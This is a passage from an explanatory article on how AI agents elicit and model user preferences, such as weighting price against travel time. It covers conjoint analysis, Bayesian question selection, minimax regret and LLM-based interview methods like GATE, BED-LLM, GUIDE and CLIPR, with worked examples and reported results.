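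The traveller would start with an imaginary flight that costs $1,900 and takes 30 hours. At $80 an hour, cutting ten hours is worth $800 to her, so she would first ask for the $1,000 price cut and then rate the time saving as 0.8 times as valuable. Dividing 1 and 0.8 by their total of 1.8 gives weights of 0.56 for price and 0.44 for time.

*Trade-off weighting* gets the same numbers without asking "how much". The agent offers her A ($900, 30 hours) or C ($1,900, 20 hours). She picks A, so the agent raises A's price until she no longer minds which she gets. That happens at $1,100, where A's price score is 0.8. So 0.8w = 1 − w, and w is again 0.56.

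With three or more attributes, the interviewer has to choose one to trade against the rest, and the choice affects the answers. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026), 336 people weighted three attributes of an apartment, using either the most or the least important attribute as the reference. The weights differed significantly between the two versions. A procedure that used both references reduced the bias.

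### Estimating weights from choices

Conjoint analysis infers the weights from choices among whole options. The traveller would see two complete flights, pick one, and repeat this with other pairs. A statistical model then finds the weights that best explain her picks. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes how companies use the method to estimate what product features are worth to buyers, and how health researchers use it to study what patients want from treatment.

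A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, with each option's utility defined as a weighted sum of its attributes. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* writes the utility gap between options j and k as W·(X_j − X_k), where X_j lists the attributes of option j and W lists the weights. Fitting the model is then a logistic regression on the differences in attributes.

Suppose the fitted weights are −0.625 per $100 and −0.5 per hour. B costs $400 more than A and saves seven hours, so its advantage is −2.5 + 3.5 = 1, and the model predicts that she picks B 73% of the time. The ratio of the weights is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, so an hour is worth 0.8 × $100 = $80 to her. If she had chosen more carelessly, both weights would have shrunk in proportion and the ratio would have stayed the same. Conjoint analysis can therefore estimate her trade-off even when the amount of noise in her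 choices is unknown.

But the ratio is meaningless if both weights are close to zero. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) warns of this after applying the method to language-model agents that chose between ways of running an emergency department, trading waiting time against opening hours. The study also showed the agents each pair of options in both orders, so that a tendency to pick the first option wouldn't distort the weights.

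One person seldom answers enough questions for an agent to estimate many weights accurately. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) had a language model guess what a user would pay for each attribute, then used the user's choices to correct the guess. Across seven datasets, this always beat starting with no information, and the guess helped about as much as data from 6 to 40 surveyed users. Most of the benefit came from the model's information about the task, not about the individual. An agent could probably use it to estimate what a typical traveller pays to save an hour, but not to tell whether a particular traveller is typical. The model's guesses were also far too confident.

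### Changing ranges and splitting attributes

Suppose flight C sells out. The traveller's preferences haven't changed, and B is still worth $160 more to her than A. But $1,300 is now the worst price and 23 hours the best time. If the agent rescales the scores to the new ranges, A gets 1 for price and 0 for time, and B gets the reverse. The price range is now worth $400 to her and the time range $560, so the price weight w should fall from 0.56 to 0.42. If the agent keeps the old weight, A scores 0.56 and B 0.44, and it books A even though she prefers B.

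Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) found that people also adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared several weighting methods. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) gives scores of 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off weights, on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is full adjustment.

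Monat illustrates the problem with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and is choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Stretching that $200 range over the whole price scale ranks the cheapest car first, even though the most expensive one is better on fuel economy, performance and style.

Monat fixes the ends of each scale at levels the person considers very good or very bad, rather than basing them on the available options. The agent might score fares on a scale from $500 to $3,000, whatever is on sale that day. Monat would then use ordinary importance ratings as weights, which works only if people have those endpoints in mind when they give the ratings. For flights, it is simpler to store the rate of $80 an hour, which doesn't depend on any range.

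The weights also change when someone divides an attribute into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail.

Suppose the traveller gives the price improvement 100 points and the time improvement 80. If the agent then splits time into flying and layovers, the two should still total 80, but she might give them 60 and 50. The weight on price drops to 100/210, or 0.48, and the implied value of an hour rises from $80 to $110. If B then sells out, the agent will book C even though she would prefer A.

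There are competing explanations for the splitting bias. Pöyhönen thinks the numbers people give mostly reflect the order of the attributes, so each additional attribute adds points. Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), propose that people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough, and they use this idea to estimate and correct the bias.

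*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) reviews earlier experiments and reports that every one on splitting found the bias, sometimes even after participants were told to avoid it. The paper also examines 61 real environmental and energy decisions, where the way analysts organised the objectives again seemed to affect the weights. But it found no general tendency towards equal weights, which is some evidence against Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation.

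Weber and colleagues found somewhat less bias when they derived weights from judgments of whole options. This is a reason to show the traveller complete flights, although the design of a conjoint analysis can still distort the weights. For example, adding intermediate prices between the same two extremes can make price look more important.

### Learning the attributes themselves

Anyone can list the main attributes of a flight, but it is harder to say what makes a good film or a well-written email. Recommender systems and personalised language models often learn the dimensions from many people's choices. The Stanford course gives the basic *factor model*, in which the utility of item j to user i is

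H_ij = U_i · V_j + Z_j.

V_j contains the item's scores on a few hidden dimensions, U_i contains the user's weights on them, and Z_j is the item's general appeal. With two dimensions, the first term is the same sum as for the flights, each weight times its score, added together. But here the computer estimates the scores as well as the weights, adjusting both until they fit the observed choices.

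Such a model is *low-rank*, meaning it uses few dimensions. For 1,000 travellers and 500 flights, there are 500,000 utilities to learn. With three dimensions, the model needs only 4,500 weights and scores, plus one number per flight for that flight's general appeal. Once the model has estimated the numbers for the flights, each new traveller adds just three unknown numbers.

Separate weights for each user also prevent opposite tastes from cancelling out. If one user likes formal answers and another likes casual ones, a reward model fitted to both will rate the two styles about equally and suit neither user, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out.

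In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for a short list of dimensions that would have names from the start. They took 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o suggest why each voter preferred the winning answer. This gave 4,469 different reasons, such as "conciseness". GPT-4o grouped them into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of votes. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

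The 21 categories cover over 89% of the 4,469 reasons GPT-4o generated. The paper describes this as capturing over 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals, but the figure doesn't measure how people differ or how well the categories predict anyone's choices. Nearly everyone wants accuracy, for example, so knowing that a user wants it does little to distinguish her from other users. As a check, 50 people looked at pairs of answers and selected likely reasons for the original vote. They chose GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time. That suggests the reasons are plausible, though these people were also guessing about somebody else's vote.

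If the attributes are known, a few comparisons may be enough to estimate one person's weights. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) does this with three or four named attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The method starts by treating all possible weights as equally likely, then chooses each comparison so that either answer should rule out about half of the remaining possibilities.

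For the traveller, w could initially be anything from 0 to 1. If she picks A over C, w is probably above 0.5. If she then picks B over A, it is probably below 0.64. Oh and colleagues lower the probability of weights that don't fit her answers, but never to zero, so the method can recover from a mistaken answer. They prove that their estimate converges on the true weights as answers accumulate, but they tested the method on simulated answers.

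*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reports less encouraging results from recovering the weights of five simulated users from limited comparisons. The estimated weights were close for a user who cared mainly about two of the five dimensions, but they wrongly emphasised the fifth dimension for a user who cared about all five equally.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied real people, with a median of six conversations each. Personal information improved predictions of their other choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points. People's differences were stable, so six conversations were probably too few to learn them. Travellers may also differ more about price and time than chatbot users do about answers. Developers can check whether personalisation is working by predicting a user's choices with the weights of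 another user chosen at random, as *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) does. If those predictions are just as good, the personal weights have added nothing.

### Dimensions without names

A factor model can predict the traveller's choices without using any dimension she would recognise. The data don't even determine which dimensions it uses. For the flights, the model could replace the price and time scores with their average and half their difference. Her weights would change from 5/9 and 4/9 to 1 and 1/9, and every flight would keep the same value. B would score 0.65 and −0.05 on the new dimensions, and its total would still be 0.644. Many other pairs of dimensions would predict her choices equally well, and with dozens of attributes mixed together, most dimensions would have no simple description.

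Named attributes let a traveller correct a record of her preferences that is wrong or out of date. If the record values an hour of her time at $80, she can object that she is short of money this month and $40 would be better. She can't do that with "0.11 on dimension 2". She also has no way to notice if the model was fitted to trips her employer paid for and so overstates her taste for expensive flights. The agent can't check preferential independence with her either, because it can't ask whether her trade-offs between two unnamed dimensions depend on a third.

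Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, try to make such models open to correction. Their method finds dimensions relevant to a set of choices and describes each in plain language that users can read and edit. They tested it on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on film choices with 449. Steering the model towards the named dimensions made it better at predicting choices it had not seen, and users' edits improved its predictions further.

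But *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* warns that ratings collected under one label can reward something else that tends to accompany it, such as answer length. The traveller might approve "values comfort" in her record without realising that the number behind it mostly tracks ticket price.

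## Choosing the next question

The traveller will tolerate only a few comparisons, so the agent needs a way to decide what to ask next. Which comparisons it picks can matter more than how many it asks, and two good ones can be enough to find her the right flight.

The standard approach is Bayesian elicitation, which works as a loop. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each utility function the traveller might have, based on other travellers or on a guess. It lists some candidate questions. For each one, it needs an *answer model*, which gives the probability of each answer from someone with a particular utility function. It then asks a question and updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

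P(u | r) = P(r | q, u) · P(u) / P(r | q).

Here u is a utility function, q is the question and r is her answer. The agent raises the probability of the utility functions under which her answer was likely and lowers the probability of the others. It repeats this until a stopping rule applies, then picks the option with the highest expected utility, averaged over the utility functions still possible. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier did much of the early work on this. His *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) gives a general version in which people sometimes answer wrongly and each question imposes a burden, such as the effort of answering it.

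In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) built such a loop for pregnant women deciding whether to be tested for Down's syndrome. The more accurate of the two tests carried a higher risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depended on how a woman felt about each possible result. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

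They estimated the prior from utilities that 51 women had given in an earlier study, using four fifths of the women at a time and testing on the rest. The program asked standard-gamble questions, but it could switch to a different outcome after each answer instead of measuring the utility of one outcome fully before moving to the next. It stopped when the expected loss from following its current recommendation fell below a threshold. With a loose threshold, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was at most 0.04 on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. With a strict threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. The program took its answers from the women's recorded utilities, so the test included no hesitation or contradictory answers.

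### Information and usefulness

Suppose the agent thinks that the traveller's price weight w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with equal probability. The three flights are then worth:

| Price weight | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

If the agent had to book now, it would choose B, with an expected value of 0.65. It has time for one question. Should it ask "A or B?" or "B or C?"

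One way to decide is by *expected information gain*, the amount by which a question should reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when the agent is certain and 1.585 bits when three weights are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(u) − Σ P(r | q) · H(u | r),

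where the sum runs over the possible answers r.

Only a traveller with w = 0.8 would choose A over B, so there is a one-in-three chance that she says "A" and the agent learns her weight exactly. Otherwise two equally likely weights remain, which is 1 bit of entropy. The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, and the gain is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits. The gain from "B or C?" is the same, because only a traveller with w = 0.2 would choose C, so the two questions are equally good by this measure.

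The alternative is the *value of information*, the amount by which a question should improve the final choice. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it as the expected utility of the best option after the answer, averaged over the answers, minus the expected utility of the best option now:

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r | q) · max E[u(x) | r] − max E[u(x)],

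where each maximum is over the available options x.

If the traveller answers "A" to "A or B?", the agent books A, worth 0.80. If she answers "B", her weight is 0.2 or 0.5, and the agent books B, the best choice, worth 0.665 on average. The expected value is (0.80 + 2 × 0.665)/3 = 0.71, so the question is worth 0.06.

If she answers "C" to "B or C?", the agent books C, which is worth 0.80. If she answers "B", her weight is 0.5 or 0.8. The agent then books A, even though she chose B over C, because A averages 0.65 across those two weights and B averages 0.635. The expected value is (0.80 + 2 × 0.65)/3 = 0.70, so this question is worth 0.05.

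The agent could also ask "A or C?" A traveller with w = 0.5 likes these two equally, and if she picks at random, the question gives only 0.667 bits. But it also raises the expected value to 0.70, so it is as useful as "B or C?" despite giving about a quarter less information.

The two measures differ because entropy includes uncertainty that has no effect on the booking. If the agent knew that w was either 0.4 or 0.5, a question that told the two apart would give a full bit of information but be worth nothing, because B is the best flight either way. Information gain makes more sense when the agent is learning about someone in general and doesn't yet know what choices it will face.

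*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that an agent can also use value of information to decide when to stop, for example when no question would add more value than its annoyance takes away. Suppose each question annoys the traveller enough to take away 0.02. "A or B?" is worth asking. If she says "B", "B or C?" is also worth asking, because it would raise the expected value from 0.665 to 0.725.

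These averages rely on the assumption that 0.80 is equally good for travellers with different price weights. Boutilier mentions the problem in a footnote and suggests that uneasy readers treat utility as money. In the flight example, the three weights correspond to valuing an hour of the traveller's time at $400, $100 and $25. Measured by total cost, "A or B?" saves an expected $175 and "B or C?" saves $200, so "B or C?" is now the better question. It identifies the traveller who values an hour at $400, and she loses the most in dollars if the agent books the wrong flight.

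### Choosing without a prior

An agent may have no good basis for its probabilities. In that case it can use *minimax regret*, which needs only a set U of utility functions that the traveller might have. The regret of an option is how much worse it is than the best option under a given utility function. The agent finds each option's largest possible regret and picks the option for which this is smallest:

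R(x, u) = max u(y) − u(x), where the maximum is over all options y

MR(x) = max R(x, u), where the maximum is over all u in U

choose the x with the smallest MR(x).

With the three price weights, A and C could each be up to 0.60 worse than the best flight. B is at most 0.18 worse, when w is 0.8, so the agent picks B. Asking "A or B?" limits the regret to 0.12, and asking "B or C?" limits it to 0.15.

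Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, turned this into a way to choose questions. Their procedure stops when some option's maximum regret is below a threshold, or when no question would improve the decision enough to be worth asking. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to systems that make a series of decisions, where specifying a reward for every situation would take a person far too long.

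Minimax regret gives a worst-case guarantee that an average cannot, provided the traveller's true utility function is in the set. But it gives a far-fetched utility function as much weight as a likely one. If the agent can't rule out that she would pay $5,000 to save an hour, that possibility may dominate its choice of questions.

### Looking more than one question ahead

Most systems evaluate one question at a time because planning a whole interview takes too much computation. An agent that works this way can stop before it has asked anything. Boutilier gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at little, but the system doesn't know which two she prefers. It can choose a gamble with a 50% chance of each of two neighbours, or a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

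If the system asks about one outcome and learns that she loves it, two pairs are still possible. The best gamble is then worth only about 0.73, so the system would still choose the safe outcome. No single answer would change its choice, so a method that looks one question ahead gives every question a value of zero and takes the safe outcome. But a few questions together would identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95.

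Boutilier treats the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The user's utility function is the hidden part, and at each step the system can ask a question or make its final choice. Even a small problem with four outcomes took more than three hours to solve before the interview, but picking each question then took hundredths of a second. The solutions were approximate, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

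### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

With the flights, the agent could list the possible weights. Nobody can list every possible taste in films. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, have a language model write a varied set of guesses about what the person wants, along with a set of candidate questions. The model then predicts how someone who fitted each guess would answer each question. From these predictions, the program calculates expected information gain in an equivalent form:

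EIG(q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | guess).

The first term is how uncertain the person's answer is now. The second is how uncertain it would still be if the person's preferences were known.

The researchers illustrate this with the game 20 Questions, where the player tries to identify a celebrity. "Is this person European?" might have an answer entropy of 0.97, falling to 0.17 once the celebrity is known, for a gain of 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" might start at 0.89 and fall only to 0.88, since knowing who the person is hardly helps predict the answer. A program that used only the initial entropy would rate the two questions almost equally.

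After each answer, the program discards guesses under which that answer had a probability below 20%, asks the model for new guesses and treats all the remaining guesses as equally likely. This only approximates Bayes' rule. The filtering is necessary because language models make guesses that contradict earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after an earlier answer had established that the person was male.

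The researchers compared BED-LLM with two simpler methods. One just asks the language model for a good next question. The other, called Split, picks the question that divides the guesses most evenly, and assumes that each guess determines the answer. These are the percentages of 100 targets that GPT-4o identified within 20 questions:

| Targets | Prompting alone | Split | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
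| Animals | 45% | 83% | 93% |
| Celebrities | 45% | 63% | 86% |
| Things | 34% | 40% | 64% |

Without the filtering, the score on animals fell to 25%. When the model chose from the same kind of candidate questions by its own judgement, it scored 70%, so the explicit calculation helped. But the method was slower than prompting alone. With another model, Qwen2.5-72B, playing all 100 animal games took about two and a half hours instead of 26 minutes.

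Choudhury and colleagues also tested film preferences, because tastes are vaguer than the identity of an animal. OpenAI's o3 model turned the ratings of 200 real people into written profiles. A language model then played each person, answered five multiple-choice questions and rated ten recommended films. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from prompting alone, most clearly when the model asking the questions and the model answering them came from different families. Using only the first term of the formula gave no improvement over prompting. No real viewer answered the questions or rated the recommendations, so the results show that BED-LLM can find out what is in a written profile, which is easier than finding out what a person likes.

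### Keeping the preferences outside the language model

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to hold the conversation but stores the preferences separately. The system, tested on investment choices, represents a person by weights on named dimensions. "Risk tolerance", for example, combines a portfolio's volatility, its share of equities and other measured features. The system keeps 200 possible sets of weights, each with a probability.

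GUIDE also stores symbolic rules, because weights can't express a requirement like "nothing above 40% risk". A hard rule removes every portfolio that breaks it, while a soft rule only makes conflicting weights less likely. Some rules come from the user. Others, such as a rule that older people tend to plan over shorter periods, come from a survey of American investors. A developer can edit or reject the survey rules before the system uses them.

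GUIDE first looks for dimensions that matter to the user and then works out how much they matter. It can ask her to compare two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a rule. It can also use any free-text comments she writes. To compare possible questions, it estimates how much each would reduce its uncertainty about how she would rank the portfolios. It also makes some adjustments, such as favouring types of question that have worked so far. It stops when its uncertainty about the ranking stays low for several rounds.

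The researchers tested the system on five simulated investors, each with a hidden utility function and played by Claude Sonnet 5. At each turn, GUIDE recommended one of 75 portfolios. They compared it with two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL, and with reduced versions of GUIDE that asked only for comparisons between portfolios. Over 50 runs per investor, the average regret, meaning the utility lost by not recommending the best portfolio, was:

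| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, no survey data or search for dimensions | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, with survey data | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, with both | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Tiwari and colleagues credit the early lead to both the survey data and the search for dimensions. But adding the survey data reduced regret only when the system could also search for dimensions. They didn't test the search without the survey data, so the data may still have helped when combined with the search.

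Mixing question types helped slightly at first but later hurt performance. By turn 15, the full system had three times the regret of the version that asked only for comparisons. The researchers think some late questions looked informative but made accurate weights less accurate. Another possible reason is that GUIDE tries to learn the order of all 75 portfolios, including ones the investor would never buy, when only the best one matters for the recommendation.

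GUIDE's lead over OPEN and PEBOL may be smaller with real investors, because the simulated investors' utility functions were weighted sums of portfolio features, which is close to the form GUIDE assumes. GUIDE had less of an advantage over ordinary language models that interviewed the investor. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the other three.

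### Bidding on bundles

The number of possible questions grows quickly when an agent buys several things that affect each other's value. Suppose a travel site auctions six unsold items, including flights, hotel rooms and a rental car. The traveller has little use for a room in a city she can't fly to, so she needs to bid on bundles, which a *combinatorial auction* allows. With k items there are 2^k − 1 bundles, which is 63 for six items and more than a million for twenty.

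Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, reduce the number of questions by inferring some of the answers. If a flight and a hotel room together are worth $1,500 to a traveller, the flight alone can't be worth more than that, as long as she can ignore a room she doesn't want. Their program keeps an upper and a lower limit on the value of each bundle, and rules out ways of dividing the items that can't be the best. In simulations with random values, the share of possible questions it had to ask fell towards zero as the number of items grew. In the worst case, though, the amount of information needed still grows exponentially.

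A language model can guess from common sense how much a person values many of the options. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), each bidder has a proxy, an agent that asks her questions and bids for her. The classical proxy asks what she would pay for a bundle, or whether she would prefer a different bundle at the current prices. The best language-model proxy starts with one open question, such as what she wants the items for, then estimates the value of every bundle she hasn't priced. If she says she only likes red fruit, it can guess that a banana adds no value, which the classical proxy would have to find out by asking. It also cuts its guesses by 25% to avoid bidding too much.

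The researchers measured how many interactions each bidder needed before the auction reached 75% efficiency, meaning that the winners valued their items at 75% of the highest possible total:

| Proxy | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | about 10 |
| Language model also guesses missing values | 4 |
| Same, with one open question | 2 |

The best proxy needed a fifth as many interactions as the classical one. Having the language model choose the questions made almost no difference. The improvement came from the open question and from guessing the answers to questions the proxy never asked.

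Guesses are less helpful when the auction needs exact values. A hybrid proxy that started with the language model and later switched to the classical method eventually reached the best allocation. But in a separate test, it needed about ten more interactions than the classical proxy to learn one bidder's exact values.

Huang and colleagues used 27 simulated bidders, who always answered truthfully, in nine auctions of six items. GPT-4o-mini played both the proxies and the bidders, which probably made the bidders easier for the proxies to predict. The researchers found that a Gemini model gave similar values from the same descriptions of the bidders. This suggests that language models agree with one another about what a described person would pay, but a real person might not agree with them.

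### When the calculation goes wrong

All of these methods can choose bad questions if the prior is wrong. Suppose the agent is sure that the traveller's price weight is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. B is the best flight for all three, so no question has any value and the agent books B without asking. If her weight is really 0.8, she would have been better off with A. Choosing questions by information gain wouldn't necessarily help. The agent might ask "A or C?", hear "A", conclude that her weight is probably 0.6, and still book B.

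Language models are prone to this kind of overconfidence. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 separate guesses from a model partway through a game about celebrities, most named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Asking the model for a varied list and weighting every guess equally reduces the problem, but the list may still omit the right answer.

The answer model can be wrong too. Suppose the traveller's weight is 0.8 but she misreads a fare and answers "B" to "A or B?" An agent that assumes perfect answers rules out 0.8, while one that allows for a 10% chance of error still gives it a probability of about 5%. If the second agent asked again and she said "A", the two answers would cancel out and all three weights would be equally likely again. This calculation holds only if her mistakes are independent. If the website hides a baggage fee, she will probably make the same mistake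 twice.

Errors also make questions less useful. With a 10% error rate, the information gain of "A or B?" falls from 0.918 to 0.48 bits, and the question's value falls from 0.06 to 0.033. An agent that ignores errors will overestimate what it can learn from a question, and may stop asking too early because it trusts the answers too much.

Even with a good prior and a good answer model, the question with the highest calculated value may be one that nobody can answer. For the three flights, that question is "Is your price weight 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8?" A correct answer would give all 1.585 bits and raise the expected value to 0.75, the highest possible, but the traveller doesn't know her price weight. Questions close to the point where she is indifferent are also hard. Chajewska and colleagues found that their program mostly avoided these, and they suggest penalizing difficult questions when calculating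 which one to ask. The agent would then need to know how difficult each question is for the traveller.

Another remedy is to make the questions easier. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) asks people to compare options described by only some of their attributes. Hudson and Sandholm let bidders give approximate values, and ask them for more precision only when it matters. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues train a model to start with general questions, such as which film genres someone likes, before asking about particular directors. They instruct their simulated users to reply "I don't know" when a profile doesn't contain the answer. A real user might answer anyway, and the agent would treat the answer as evidence of what she wants.

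## Instructions, interviews and past choices as sources of preference information

An AI agent can learn a traveller's preferences from her written instructions, her answers to its questions, or her past bookings. Instructions take her a minute to write and cover only what she thinks of in that minute. An interview takes longer but can bring up things she would have left out. Using her past bookings requires no extra effort from her, but she made them for reasons the agent may not know.

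### Written instructions

People often describe their preferences in general terms, such as "comfortable" or "good value". *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* tested how well such descriptions match what people reward, using data from 1,396 chatbot users. Each user rated the importance of seven qualities, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety, and then held several conversations. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and the user scored every answer.

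The researchers first measured each quality with a simple property of the text. For factual accuracy, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. On average, people who rated a quality as more important did not favour the matching text property more than others did. But they did give higher scores to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. The stated priorities therefore carried some information about people's preferences, though a computer couldn't easily translate them into features of an answer.

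Concrete requests were easier to use. The survey never asked about length, although length was more strongly associated with scores than any other feature the researchers measured. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight when scoring later conversations. Their ratings of the seven qualities didn't predict this. For the traveller, "no layovers over three hours" is probably more useful to the agent than "comfort matters to me". But people don't reliably volunteer such details. The researchers detected requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, although their method missed many indirect requests.

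### Interviews by a language model

An agent can ask for the details that people leave out. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe a way of doing this called *Generative Active Task Elicitation* (GATE), which they first released in 2023. Written instructions let people use their own words, but nobody follows up on what they write. Older interactive methods do follow up, but only by asking people to label examples from a fixed collection. GATE combines free text with follow-up questions:

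1. A developer gives a language model a short description of the task, such as learning which articles a user would like to read.
2. The model writes whatever question it thinks would be most informative, given the conversation so far.
3. The user answers in her own words, and the program adds the exchange to the transcript.
4. The model keeps asking questions for five minutes.
5. A language model reads the transcript and a new case, and estimates the probability that the user would say yes to it.

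GATE doesn't calculate expected information gain or the value of information. It relies on the model's judgement about what to ask.

Li and colleagues tried three types of question. The model could make up an example for the user to judge, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open-ended one. For the traveller, these might be "Would you take a 30-hour flight for $900?", "Do you mind overnight layovers?" and "What made your last long trip unpleasant?"

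The GATE experiments tested 388 people on three tasks, using GPT-4 both to ask the questions and to make the predictions. In one task, people decided which of 16 online articles they would like to read. In another, they judged whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in 28 situations. In the third, they decided which of 54 strings of text looked like valid email addresses, which is more about what people believe than what they want. Each person used one method for up to five minutes, then answered all the test cases for that task. Some people wrote a prompt instead of being interviewed, and in the article task others labelled real articles.

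The researchers measured how much more probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers than it had before it knew anything about that person. They averaged this improvement over the five minutes, so methods that improved the predictions sooner scored higher. For articles and email addresses, open-ended questions scored significantly higher than written prompts. They scored about the same for the moral question. The advantage was less often significant for predictions made after the full five minutes, so part of the benefit of an interview was speed.

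People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so. Yes-or-no questions and examples were especially easy, though open-ended questions gave the most consistent results.

People who wrote prompts also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the moral task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. In the email task, one person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4's predictions on that task were slightly worse with written prompts than with no information, though this may have been chance.

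Interviews can mislead a model too. One person was asked whether an email address should contain a period after the @ sign, answered "no", and later accepted an address that had one. Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise, but the person may have meant only that a period wasn't required. When the researchers reran the predictions with GPT-4o, that model treated the answer as a ban, while GPT-4 did not.

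An interviewer can also waste the user's time by staying on one topic. The open model Mixtral spent more than ten turns asking one user about their interest in post-apocalyptic fiction. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral returned to the same theme by asking whether they had read about running as a way to build resilience for emergencies.

A much longer interview can reveal more. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes a study by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the interviews to language models. The models reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Models that knew only people's demographics managed about 70%. Few travellers would sit through two hours of questions to book a flight, but they might for an agent that will handle their purchases for years. (Claude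 also interviewed Anthropic employees before trading their belongings for them in Anthropic's *Project Deal*.)

### Turning the conversation into rules

With GATE, the model infers the user's preferences from the whole transcript each time it makes a decision. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), the model instead writes a short list of rules. The system, CLIPR, starts with about ten sample requests, each with several possible actions but no indication of which one the user prefers. It asks the user about attributes that differ between the actions and that the conversation hasn't covered. It writes the rules once it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit on questions.

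CLIPR then tracks how often it makes the choice the user wanted. If its accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, it can ask another question and draft new rules. It adopts them only if they would have done at least as well as the old rules on recent decisions, which protects the record from a single careless answer. When Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading feedback, CLIPR adopted only 8 of the 33 revisions it drafted.

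They compared CLIPR with GATE and with CIPHER, which learns from the user's corrections. These are the percentages of decisions that matched the user's preferences, averaged over several language models:

| Task | No preference information | GATE | CIPHER (better version) | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 50.3% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| Tidying a house | 28.0% | 33.8% | 44.4% | 47.8% |
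| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 67.1% |

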